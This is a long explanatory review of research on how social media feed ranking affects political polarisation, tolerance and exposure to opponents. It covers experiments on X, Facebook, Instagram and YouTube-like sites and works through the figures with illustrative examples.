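Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared feeds with the values people say they hold. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Each person completed a questionnaire on 19 basic values, ranging from humility to hedonism (Stanford HAI, *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You*, 2026). An extension collected posts from each person's "For You" feed and "Following" feed, which contains posts from accounts the person has chosen. The researchers scored these posts on the same 19 values.

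Posts from followed accounts reflected users' values, but the posts X was more likely to promote tended to express values the user did not hold. For example, if a user rated tolerance highly and dominance low, X would tend to promote posts that put dominance first.

A related experiment, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), let people configure a feed around values they chose, and found no correlation between its order and the order of their engagement feed. No correlation would mean that X's ranking is unrelated to people's values. The negative correlation in the study by Epstein and colleagues is worse, because it means that the ranking tends to place posts that match people's values lower.

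Replies may explain why. People mostly liked and reposted what matched their values, but often replied to what didn't, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Although replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, they could still matter a great deal because X weights them so heavily. For example, X might predict that Marta will give 93 likes and 7 replies. At the August 2026 weights of 0.5 per like and 5 per reply, the likes add 46.5 points and the replies 35, so 7% of her interactions supply 43% of the points. At the 2023 reply weight of 13.5, the replies would supply 67%.

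The mismatch was greatest among Democrats. Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats saw many posts that clashed with their values and argued in the replies, and that X responded by showing them more of these posts. Epstein told 404 Media that X may carry more right-wing content overall, or that Democrats may be more inclined to reply to posts they disagree with. The researchers observed feeds without changing them, and they call for an experiment to test whether replying causes the mismatch.

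Posts that clash with a person's values do not always come from political opponents. A left-wing celebrity showing off a new yacht might offend Marta's values more than Karl's calm defence of spending cuts. The study supports the claim that engagement can pull a feed away from what people care about, but it does not measure how many of the unwelcome posts came from political opponents.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, replied that the description was out of date. Bier agreed that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of "ragebait" (posts that provoke people into responding), but said that in July 2026 X had given the predictor a 15-fold boost for friends' posts, which had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If Bier meant the boost in the August code, that code adds 15 to a reply weight of 5, so the weight increases fourfold, not 15-fold. The change should move friends'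 posts above strangers' provocations, but X can still treat an angry reply to a stranger as a reason to show similar posts.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

To find out how hostile posts affect people, researchers have to change how many of those posts people see. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X without the company's help. Their browser extension intercepted each participant's feed and sent it to a server, where a language model scored the political posts. The feed then appeared in a new order, after a delay of about three seconds.

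The model checked each post for eight things, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence, opposition to cooperation between the parties, and biased treatment of political facts. A post with at least four counted as hostile. Before the researchers changed anything, about a third of the political posts that participants saw counted as hostile, or roughly one in ten of all the posts they saw.

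In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed the ten-day study. Their feeds were unchanged for the first three days. Over the next seven, one experiment with 727 people moved hostile posts far down the treatment group's feeds, while another with 529 people added hostile posts to the treatment group's feeds. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds kept their usual order. The table shows the differences from the control groups, as reported in the 2024 preprint by Piccardi and colleagues.

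| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, the day after | +2.11 degrees | −2.48 degrees |
| Warmth while using the feed | +3.24 degrees | −2.56 degrees |
| Anger while using the feed | −5.05 points | +5.13 points |

Warmth and anger are both measured on scales from 0 to 100. Northeastern University, where one of the researchers works, also gives the published effect as about two degrees in each direction.

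The effect was about two degrees on a 100-degree scale, but the researchers make it sound larger by comparing it with about three years of growing dislike between American parties. The 95% confidence interval for moving posts down runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or almost twice the estimate. The change in anger had disappeared by the final survey, and nobody measured warmth again after that. Still, most participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they are unlikely to have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

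The researchers added hostile posts that agreed with the participant's own politics. Marta would have seen more posts by left-wingers attacking conservatives, but no more posts by conservatives. A feed can therefore make people colder towards their opponents without showing them more of their opponents' posts.

The other experiment ranked hostile posts lower in the feed whichever political side they came from, so it cannot show whether participants grew warmer towards the other party because they saw fewer hostile posts from opponents or fewer attacks on opponents from allies. But if many of the posts came from the other party, participants grew warmer towards it while seeing less of it, whereas the simplest version of the filter bubble argument implies that they should have grown colder.

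Another of the study's results counts against the rival account. Political posts got more engagement than non-political ones, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Engagement ranking might favour politics in general, and bring in hostility only because so much political posting is hostile. The audit by Milli and colleagues suggests otherwise, since hostility was more common among the political tweets that Twitter's ranking picked. However, the audit measured what the algorithm selected from a far larger supply, while the first study measured what participants clicked on.

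Moving hostile posts also did not significantly change how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted. A company might therefore lose little by showing fewer of them, although the researchers acknowledge that a larger study could find a small drop in engagement.

### Contact that sorts people into camps

Contact with opponents may do harm even without ranking. Törnberg (2022) argues in *How digital media drive affective polarization through partisan sorting* that digital media polarise people by bringing them into contact with others outside their local circle. In Törnberg's simulation, this happens even though any two people who interact become more alike.

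An invented example shows how this is possible. People in a flat town like cycle lanes, while people in a hilly town don't. At first they talk mostly to their neighbours, so their opinion of cycle lanes depends on their town, not their party. Then they start talking online to people from both towns. Suppose they are more easily influenced by people who vote as they do, and cycling catches on with the left.

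| Support for cycle lanes | Left-wing voters | Right-wing voters |
|---|---|---|
| Flat town, before | 80% | 80% |
| Hilly town, before | 20% | 20% |
| Both towns, after | 80% | 20% |

Overall support for cycle lanes is 50% before and after. Left-wing voters in the hilly town and right-wing voters in the flat town have moved closer to the people who influenced them. But anyone who knows how a person votes can now guess their view of cycle lanes. If the same thing happens with diets, cars and football teams, voters on the two sides will have little left in common.

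Törnberg draws here on the sociologist Lewis Coser, who held that a stable society still has conflicts, but they cut across one another. Marta and Karl vote differently but might both want to save the local hospital, so each has a reason to stay on good terms with the other. The University of Amsterdam's *Social media polarize politics for a different reason than you might think* (2022) gives an American example, in which Republicans in Mississippi may be closer to the Democrats there than to Republicans in Texas. In the same release, Törnberg compares social media to the island in *Lord of the Flies*, where boys form rival tribes and fight.

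The model shows that contact could divide people in this way, but it does not show that this has happened. In Hendrix's (2022) interview, *Model Suggests Digital Media Contributing to "Maelstrom" of Societal Division*, Törnberg said that science cannot conclusively settle whether social media cause polarisation, because nobody can observe the same society without them. Törnberg also accepts that some echo chambers exist, such as the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront. Nor does Törnberg regard the less polarised America of the 1950s as an example to follow, since its politics stayed calm partly by excluding questions such as racial equality.

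If Törnberg is right, switching to a chronological feed would not solve the problem, because Marta could still follow left-wing nurses from all over the country. It would also be harder to say how much contact with difference is healthy. Sunstein wants people to encounter views they did not choose, but in the two towns, wider contact eroded the differences within each party.

### What ranking teaches people to post

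All of these studies take the supply of posts as given. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking also changes the supply. It gives some messages a larger audience, and people who post learn which ones spread and write more like them. The commentary is about misinformation, but the argument applies equally to hostility.

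Twitter gives politicians an incentive to dismiss their opponents. *Why Twitter Sometimes Rewards What Most People Disapprove of* examined 6,135 tweets by US senators and found that those dismissing opponents got more likes and retweets than those engaging with them constructively. Yet when 856 members of the public were asked, they if anything preferred the constructive tweets. A senator who went by likes and retweets would therefore get the wrong idea of what voters like. The study does not show that any senator became ruder as a result.

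If people do adapt their posts to what ranking rewards, comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one understates the effect of ranking. Milli and colleagues found hostility in 38% of the political tweets in the chronological feed and 46% in the ranked one, a difference of 8 percentage points. Suppose the chronological figure would have been 30% if ranking had never rewarded hostility. The full effect would then be 16 points, but the comparison would show only half of it because the other half had raised hostility in both feeds. Experiments that change the feeds of a few hundred people have the same problem, since the treatment and control groups read posts by the same people.

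This means ranking could have little effect on any one reader's opinions over a few weeks and still make public debate nastier over several years. It also makes the argument hard to test. Researchers would need to change the ranking for a whole community and watch what its members write, or find a platform that changed its ranking suddenly and compare posts from before and after.

### Which opponents disappear

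Ranked feeds on Twitter in 2023 still showed posts from the other political side. Milli and colleagues also cite a Facebook experiment in which ranking increased content from both sides, though more from the reader's own. But in 2024, Ye and colleagues audited X with 120 accounts and found that left-leaning and right-leaning accounts mostly got less from the other side. Differences in behaviour might explain the contradiction, because an account that never posts angry replies gives the algorithm none to learn from. The ranking had also changed by 2024.

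Engagement ranking could have opposite effects on different people. Someone who ignores opponents would see fewer of them, while someone who argues with them would see more. An average across both groups might show no change.

Ranking could also do both to one person. Marta scrolls past Karl's posts and argues with the commentator, so her feed can end up showing her fewer posts like Karl's and more like the commentator's. Suppose 11 in every 100 political posts in her chronological feed come from conservatives, and 7 of those are calm. In her ranked feed, 16 come from conservatives, and 5 of those are calm. A researcher who counted conservative posts would conclude that ranking had broadened her feed, although she now sees fewer of the calm posts that might help her understand why Karl votes as he does.

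Pariser's claim still holds in this narrower form, as a claim about which opponents people see, and this changes the remedy. Adding more conservative posts to Marta's feed would do little good if the ranking chose the ones most likely to make her reply, and showing her only what she asks for might remove conservatives altogether. The section "Ways to bring difference back into feeds" covers bridging-based ranking, which instead promotes posts that people on both sides approve of.

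## What happens to political views when the feed is changed

A feed can hide political opponents, or show only the angriest of them, without changing anyone's mind. To test whether feeds change political views, researchers randomly assign people to different feeds and later compare their views. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups can't arise merely because people who already had strong views were shown more partisan feeds.

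Many of these experiments report effects in standard deviations (s.d.), which measure how widely people's answers vary. A shift of 0.1 s.d. would move someone from the middle of a group to above about 54% of it.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Meta and outside academics ran several experiments around the 2020 US presidential election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes one in which some Facebook and Instagram users got a chronological feed and others kept the usual ranked one. A news report, *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023), puts the number of volunteers at around 40,000. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes the other main experiment, in which 23,377 Facebook users all kept the ranked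 feed. For about half of them, the researchers moved down everything from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. Both experiments ran from 24 September to 23 December.

Facebook's software estimated each user's politics, and the researchers judged the politics of a page or group by its audience. A post counted as like-minded if it came from a like-minded source, so a left-wing friend's holiday photos would count as like-minded content for Marta. The table shows what participants saw on Facebook. The figures for the chronological feed come from Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023).

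| Share of what people saw | Usual feed | Chronological feed | Like-minded sources moved down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% | 36.2% |
| Cross-cutting sources | 20.7% | 18.7% | 27.9% |
| Everything else | 25.6% | 33.2% | 35.9% |
| Like-minded posts per cross-cutting post | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

The chronological feed was a weak test of the filter bubble claim, because it showed people less content from both political sides without changing the balance between them. On Facebook, it also increased content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds and reduced uncivil content by almost half. People spent much less time on both platforms. Iyer reports that they spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, so some of them replaced one ranked feed with another.

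Nyhan and colleagues reduced the number of posts people saw from like-minded sources. People in the treatment group saw 92 on a typical day, compared with 143 in the control group, but they were more likely to engage with the ones they saw.

Neither experiment had a significant effect on attitudes. Guess and colleagues found no change in affective polarisation, in how far apart people were on the issues, or in political knowledge. Nyhan and colleagues tested eight main measures, including affective polarisation, extreme views and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on all eight.

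One reason may be that Facebook feeds contain little politics. Political content made up 6.9% of the median American user's feed. At that rate, only three or four of the 51 like-minded posts that disappeared each day would have been political. The true number was probably higher, because participants saw more political posts from like-minded sources than other users did. But it was still small compared with everything people heard about the election from television, friends and family.

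Two related experiments in 2020 also found no effect on polarisation. Iyer describes one that removed all reshared posts from people's feeds, which reduced the share of news from untrustworthy sources from 6.2% to 2.5%. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* describes the other, in which researchers removed political advertisements for six weeks.

### Meta's emergency changes

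During these experiments, Meta was also changing Facebook's ranking for everyone. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes, although they used the ranked feed as their point of comparison.

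Using a separate set of Meta's data, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021. That period includes 51 of the experiment's 91 days.

Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, or 59 on a scale where the chronological feed is 100. If the emergency changes had lowered the ranked feed's figure by 24% throughout the experiment, Facebook's ordinary ranking would have produced a figure of 78, only 22% below the chronological feed. This calculation is rough, since the changes covered only part of the experiment and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues add that a surge of false stories after the election may have hidden part of the reduction caused by the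 changes.

Guess and colleagues replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the ranking Facebook used at the time, and that their paper had warned that a different ranking system might give different results. They stood by their conclusions, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Meta said it had been open about the changes. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced them but that the researchers had not discussed them much. The journal *Science*, which had published the experiment, ran an editorial to give the problem more prominence than a letter would have, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

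The reply correctly describes what the experiment compared. But the original paper also concluded that algorithms may not be the root cause of growing polarisation, and a comparison with an emergency version of the feed is weak support for that. Bagchi and colleagues measured misinformation, not attitudes, so nobody knows whether the experiment would still have detected no effect on attitudes if it had used the ordinary feed. If the emergency changes made the ranked feed calmer as well as more accurate, they would have made any harm from ordinary ranking harder to detect.

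The same changes affected the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, although both groups in that experiment had a ranked feed. A later critique, *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, argues that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the changes, and that other researchers can't easily replicate results that depend on Meta's classifiers. The academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over their papers, but they could not control what Meta did to Facebook while they were studying it.

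*Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) notes that Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025. The ranked feed of 2020 is therefore a poor guide to what Americans see on Facebook today.

### Slanted videos and slanted news

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built their own site that looked like YouTube, so they knew exactly how it ranked videos. They filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control and the minimum wage and ran four experiments with 8,883 people.

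In the first three experiments, participants watched an opening video and then repeatedly chose the next one from four recommendations. Liberals started with a liberal video and conservatives with a conservative one, while moderates got one or the other at random. A balanced system always offered two videos from each side. A slanted system offered three from the same side as the video just watched and one from the other. Participants watched for 23 minutes on average, according to the Computational Social Science Lab's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. They then answered questions about their views.

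The slanted system affected which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but had no consistent effect on their opinions. The lab mentions one exception, a slight move to the right among conservatives. In the fourth experiment, some people watched a fixed series of increasingly extreme videos, designed to imitate the "rabbit holes" that YouTube's critics describe. This did not make their views more extreme either.

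The two systems differed less than they may seem to. A viewer who always picked videos in favour of a higher minimum wage would be offered at least two under the balanced system and three under the slanted one, so she could watch the same videos under both. Only people who sometimes choose the other side would end up watching different videos. Moderates could not choose their opening video, and it did affect their views. This suggests that slanted videos can influence people without firm opinions, and that the recommendations had little effect partly because people chose for themselves.

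Liu and colleagues argue that the burden of proof now falls on anyone who claims that algorithms polarise people. That is fair for the popular claim that a few slanted recommendations radicalise an ordinary viewer, but less fair for claims about years of use or about a small number of susceptible people, which the researchers say their experiments cannot test.

An experiment with news gave the filter bubble claim more support. Ludwig, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Putting ‘filter bubble’ effects to the test*, used a working news recommender that selected articles according to people's politics and interest in politics. The experiment had 1,786 participants in Germany and 1,306 in the United States. In both countries, a recommender that favoured people's own side made the opinions of political moderates more polarised but did not increase affective polarisation.

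Nyhan and colleagues found no such difference between moderates and people with extreme views. But the news recommender selected only news, whereas news and politics made up a small part of people's Facebook feeds. Ludwig and colleagues also gave some people more like-minded content, while Nyhan and colleagues reduced it. Adding such content may polarise moderates even if removing it does not make anyone more moderate.

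The German results also suggest that politically balanced news, the obvious remedy, may not help everyone. Compared with a random selection of news, a balanced one reduced affective polarisation among moderates but increased it among people with extreme views. If that holds elsewhere, the same balanced feed could make Marta's undecided neighbour more tolerant and an activist less so.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

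The Meta experiments removed ranking from the feeds of people who were already used to it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested what happens when people start using a ranked feed. The researchers did not need X's cooperation, because X already let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed.

In July 2023, researchers recruited American X users through the polling company YouGov and asked whether they normally used the chronological feed or the one ranked by an algorithm. They then randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Surveys at the beginning and end were completed by 4,965 people. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed, so the experiment switched the algorithm on for some users and off for others.

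The table compares people who switched with similar users who stayed where they were. Differences are in percentage points.

| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Use X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Give priority to issues that matter to Republicans, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
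| Do not view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follow any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the first column are statistically significant, and none of those in the second are. When Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index, switching the algorithm on made people 0.12 standard deviations more conservative (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). A shift of that size would move someone from the middle of the group to a position more conservative than about 55% of it. The effect is small, but it is as large as the smallest effect that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out on Facebook, where they measured different attitudes.

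Switching the algorithm off did not reverse this. The index moved 0.02 s.d. to the right among people who switched it off, which is indistinguishable from no change. An equal and opposite effect would have moved it about 0.12 s.d. to the left. A small sample can't explain this, because about three times as many people had started with the ranked feed as with the chronological one.

### Why switching it off changed so little

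Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow are part of the answer. Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the ranked feed, and liberal posts 3% more common. Political activists wrote 27.3% of the posts in the ranked feed, up from 21.5% in the other feed, while the share from news organisations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%. Entertainment gained the most and made up about half of what people saw.

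People who switched the algorithm on began to follow some of the accounts it showed them, especially conservative activists. The number of liberal accounts they followed did not increase. As a result, by the end, even their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting.

Suppose Karl uses the chronological feed and follows 50 accounts, 10 of them conservative activists, and that every account posts equally often. Activists write 20% of his feed. He switches to the ranked feed for seven weeks, where he finds and follows eight more activists. If he then switches back, activists write 18/58 of his chronological feed, or 31%. A friend who has used the ranked feed for years may have followed the same eight accounts long ago. If researchers switch off the friend's ranking, the friend still follows those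 activists, so an experiment that only switches ranking off would miss their effect.

This could help explain why the chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram did not change people's attitudes. It also means that ranking partly shapes whom people befriend and follow, which the 2015 Facebook study treated as separate from ranking.

This explanation is probably incomplete. Switching the algorithm on raised the share of people who followed any conservative account from 8.0% to 11.7%, so most participants still followed none. Views that people formed while using the ranked feed may last longer than seven weeks, regardless of whom they follow. The researchers also infer that the algorithm's effects persist by comparing people who started with different feeds, because they did not switch it on and then off again for the same people.

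The researchers assigned people to feeds at random, but people had chosen their original feeds themselves. Those who had picked the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more interested in hard news. Adjusting for such differences left the results much the same, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that they could not adjust for traits such as a desire for control. People who seek out the chronological setting may also react differently to being switched to an algorithmic feed.

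### Opinions without hostility

People's opinions on Ukraine and the Trump investigations moved, but neither switch changed their party loyalties or affective polarisation. On a combined measure of the two, the effect was −0.004 s.d. for switching the algorithm on and 0.002 s.d. for switching it off.

Feelings about parties can shift slightly within a few weeks, although Gauthier and colleagues suggest they are too firmly fixed. Piccardi and colleagues changed them in ten days by moving hostile posts up or down. That experiment targeted hostile posts, whereas X's algorithm changed the whole feed and added a lot of entertainment. Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter also found that people felt worse about opponents just after reading ranked tweets. If such feelings wear off quickly, a survey at the end of seven weeks could miss them.

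### More conservative posts for Democrats

If X's algorithm had created a simple filter bubble, it would have shown Democrats fewer conservative posts. It showed them more.

| Conservative share of political posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 5.4% | 9.3% |
| Republicans and independents | 52.4% | 54.2% |
| Gap | 47.0 points | 44.9 points |

The algorithm raised the share of conservative posts in both groups' feeds and made the feeds slightly more alike. Most of the gap between the groups already existed in the chronological feeds, which contain only posts from accounts people chose to follow. Posts by activists were an exception, because in both groups the algorithm favoured activists from the user's own side more strongly than those from the other side. By that measure X did reinforce people's politics, even though Democrats saw a larger share of conservative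 posts overall.

The shift to the right seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. If so, the two groups' opinions moved further apart while their feeds became a little more similar. The sample was too small to test this difference reliably, but it is a reason for caution about using the variety in people's feeds to predict whether they will come to agree. The extra conservative posts also did not make Democrats' views noticeably more liberal, which counts against a simple version of the fear that opposing posts push people further towards their own side.

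These results are from X in the summer of 2023, after Elon Musk had bought the company but about a year before he endorsed Trump. An earlier study, cited by Gauthier and colleagues, found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content under its previous owners. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the shift may be a by-product of ranking by engagement, which happened to favour conservative posts at the time and could favour other views elsewhere. X has rebuilt its ranking system since the experiment, so the direction and size of the effect may have changed.

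### What a null result can exclude

When researchers find no significant effect, the most useful figure is the largest effect still consistent with their data. For Nyhan and colleagues, that is about 0.12 standard deviations, which rules out the idea that seeing fewer like-minded posts for three months would transform the average user's politics. Smaller effects could still matter in a close election. Before the experiment, the researchers calculated that a sample of about 24,000 would let them detect a change of 1.6 percentage points in how people voted, and some elections are decided by smaller margins.

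An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose that like-minded content pushes 2% of users a full standard deviation towards extreme views and does nothing to the rest. The average effect would be 0.02 s.d., well inside the range that Nyhan and colleagues could not rule out, but 2% of Facebook's 231 million monthly American users in 2020 would be about 4.6 million people. Nyhan and colleagues did look for vulnerable groups, by ideology, digital literacy and other characteristics, and found no significant effect in any of 272 comparisons. This makes a large effect on any of those groups less likely, but it doesn't rule out an effect on people whom no survey question identifies, or on people who would never volunteer for a study.

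Short experiments may also miss effects that build up over years. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, liken experiments that take something away to asking long-time users of a language app to stop for a week. The users would still speak the language, but this would not show that the app had taught them nothing. Feeds may similarly have shaped people's views over ten years in ways that three months without ranking can't undo. Nyhan and colleagues found that the effect did not vary with how long people had been on Facebook, but everyone in their experiment already had an account, and they call for longer studies and studies of new users. They reduced like-minded content because increasing it seemed ethically riskier, and they accept that an increase might have had a larger effect.

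Bak-Coleman and colleagues have a more basic objection, which is that people on a social network affect one another. Guess and colleagues gave some people chronological feeds, but the friends of those people still had ranked feeds and shared what they found there. Let Y(own, others) be a person's hostility to the other party, given that person's feed and everyone else's. The experiment measures

Y(chronological, ranked) − Y(ranked, ranked)

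whereas a law that abolished ranking would have the effect

Y(chronological, chronological) − Y(ranked, ranked)

Suppose Marta's hostility is 40 out of 100 when everyone has a ranked feed. If she alone switches to a chronological feed, it falls to 39, because her friends still share the same furious posts. If everyone switches, it falls to 30, because people have less reason to write furious posts. An experiment that switched only individual users would detect the 1-point drop but not the full 10-point drop. Previous studies of which posts ranking rewards suggest one way the larger drop could happen (see "How feeds present opponents").

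To avoid the problem, researchers would have to assign a person's friends and family to the same feed as that person, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no experiment that has done so. The problem also applies to experiments that found an effect. The shift of 0.12 standard deviations on X is the effect on people who switched feeds while others kept theirs, and switching a whole country could have a larger or smaller effect.

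This argument shows that ranking could have large effects that experiments on individuals would miss, but it is not evidence that such effects exist. Since no null result could count against the claim, it needs support from other evidence. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point to studies that compare areas as internet access and social media spread unevenly between them. These studies have fairly consistently linked both technologies to more hate crime, lower trust, and greater polarisation or support for populists. But when social media reaches a town, people get new contacts, rumours and campaign messages as well as ranked feeds, so the studies can't show how much of the effect is due to personalisation.

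Researchers could get closer by changing the ranking for some whole communities and not for others. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend recruiting connected parts of a network instead of scattered individuals. The results would be less precise, because an experiment with 20,000 people in 50 communities has only 50 units to compare, and one local scandal could shift views across a whole community. The experiment would also need a platform's cooperation, or a regulator able to compel it, because a browser extension can change what volunteers see but not what all their friends see.

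## Tolerance, biased judgement and social separation

Critics of filter bubbles expect people who lose contact with difference to become less tolerant, judge less well and live more separately. The feed experiments mostly measured opinions and feelings about parties, which cover only part of these predicted effects. Marta could dislike Karl's party as much as ever and still defend its right to hold a rally outside her hospital. She could also grow fonder of conservatives in general without making friends with another one.

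### Hearing the other side's reasons

Researchers often define political tolerance as a willingness to uphold the civil liberties of groups one dislikes. In a 2002 paper, the political scientist Diana Mutz examined whether talking to opponents encourages it, using a survey taken shortly before the 1996 US presidential election. Interviewers asked people to name up to three others with whom they discussed politics, and how much they agreed with each. People who heard more disagreement could give more legitimate reasons for views they rejected, and they were more tolerant. A laboratory experiment that varied which views people met gave some support to the idea that hearing the other side was the cause. On this account, people can become more tolerant by learning that their opponents have reasons for their views, even if those reasons don't persuade them.

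Most people had few conversations of this kind. In *Facilitating Communication Across Lines of Political Difference*, Mutz and Martin (2001) found that Americans came across far more opposing views in the news media than among the people they talked to. Few towns had more than one daily newspaper, so readers could not easily pick one that agreed with them. Reporters quoted both sides, and readers could consider an opponent's argument without the discomfort of facing that person.

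A personalised feed shows each reader a different selection, which removes the first of these safeguards. If feeds have replaced the town newspaper, people may have lost their main source of reasons for opposing views, even if they still talk to the same friends. But this is an inference from how newspapers worked in the 1990s, and some ranked feeds show people more from the other side than a chronological feed would.

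Mutz (2025), in *The persistence of cross-cutting discussion in a politicized public sphere*, repeated the survey before the 2020 election, with the same questions in the same order. Tolerance had fallen by about 9% of its 1996 level, even though the number of opponents with whom people discussed politics had hardly changed. The average number of people with whom someone discussed politics rose from 1.66 to 2.01, and almost all the growth came from like-minded people.

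When Mutz separated the two kinds of contact, having many like-minded contacts predicted low tolerance better than having few opposing ones did. Mutz now considers the earlier emphasis on opponents misplaced. Suppose Marta used to discuss politics with Ana, who agrees with her, and Karl, who doesn't. She now also discusses it with Ben and Carla, who both agree with her. She hears as much from Karl as before, but he has gone from half of her political contacts to a quarter. Similarly, the gap between the number of reasons Americans could give for their own side and for the other more than doubled, mainly because they could give many more for their own.

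This suggests that a feed might reduce tolerance by adding agreement, even if it hides nobody. But the survey gives little sign that online contacts were responsible. The interviewers made clear that people could name contacts they knew only online, and just 2% of the contacts named came from social media or other online sources. However, the survey could have missed the influence of feeds, because someone who reads political posts without replying has no discussion partner to name. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because intolerant people may seek out people who agree with them, and Mutz ran no new experiment in 2020.

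Like-minded contact also has a benefit, since in both years people with more of it were more likely to say they would vote. If more political conversations were between people who disagree, a country might therefore become more tolerant but have lower turnout.

### Paid to listen, or merely invited

Two experiments on real platforms gave people more content from the other side, and they are often cited against each other. *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018) reports one of them, which began in October 2017 with a survey of 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. A week later, the researchers offered a random selection of respondents $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organisations and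 campaign groups on the opposing side, but participants did not know this in advance. They could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions, some of which checked whether they had read the messages.

Bail and colleagues measured people's views on ten policy statements using a seven-point scale. Republicans who received the offer became 0.12 points more conservative, or about 0.11 standard deviations. Democrats became 0.02 points more liberal, which is indistinguishable from no change.

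The estimated effect is much larger, at 0.60 points, for the 53 Republicans who answered every question about the messages correctly. The method assumes that the offer changed only these 53 people and credits the whole change to them, so the larger figure is not separate evidence that closer reading had a stronger effect. The 316 Republicans who received the offer moved by an average of 0.12 points, or about 38 points in total. Dividing that total by 53 gives about 0.7 points each, close to the published figure. If people who read only some of the messages also changed their views, 0.60 is too high.

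Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, found a more encouraging result on Facebook. In early 2018, 37,494 Americans recruited through Facebook advertisements completed a survey. Near the end, Levy invited some of them to subscribe to up to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC and the *New York Times*, and others to up to four conservative ones, such as Fox News and the *Wall Street Journal*. A control group received no invitation. About half of those invited subscribed to at least one outlet, without payment, and Facebook's ranking then determined which of the outlet's posts they saw.

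About two months later, 17,635 people answered a second survey. The table compares people invited to follow outlets from the other side with those invited to follow outlets from their own. The last column gives the estimated effect on those who subscribed.

| | Everyone invited | Subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| Index of hostility to the other party | −0.03 s.d. | −0.06 s.d. |
| Gap in warmth between the two parties, out of 100 | −0.58 degrees | −0.96 degrees |

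The effects are small, but the intervention was also small. For comparison, Levy calculates that the gap in warmth grew by 3.8 to 10.5 degrees from 1996 to 2016, depending on which survey respondents are counted. The outlets' slant had no detectable effect on people's political opinions.

The two experiments conflict less than their titles suggest, because Bail and colleagues measured policy views, while Levy found a reduction in hostility. Karl could read liberal posts for a month, become more certain that spending should fall, and still think better of the people who disagree with him. The results conflict directly only on opinions, where Bail and colleagues found a shift among Republicans and Levy found none.

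Several differences in design could account for that. Bail and colleagues' messages came largely from political elites, who are more polarised than ordinary voters, while Levy's participants received posts from news organisations. Bail and colleagues also paid and quizzed Twitter users, which gave them a reason to read posts they would normally have skipped. Levy told the American Economic Association that nobody in the Facebook experiment had to read anything. People who volunteer to hear the other side may well respond differently from people paid to do so.

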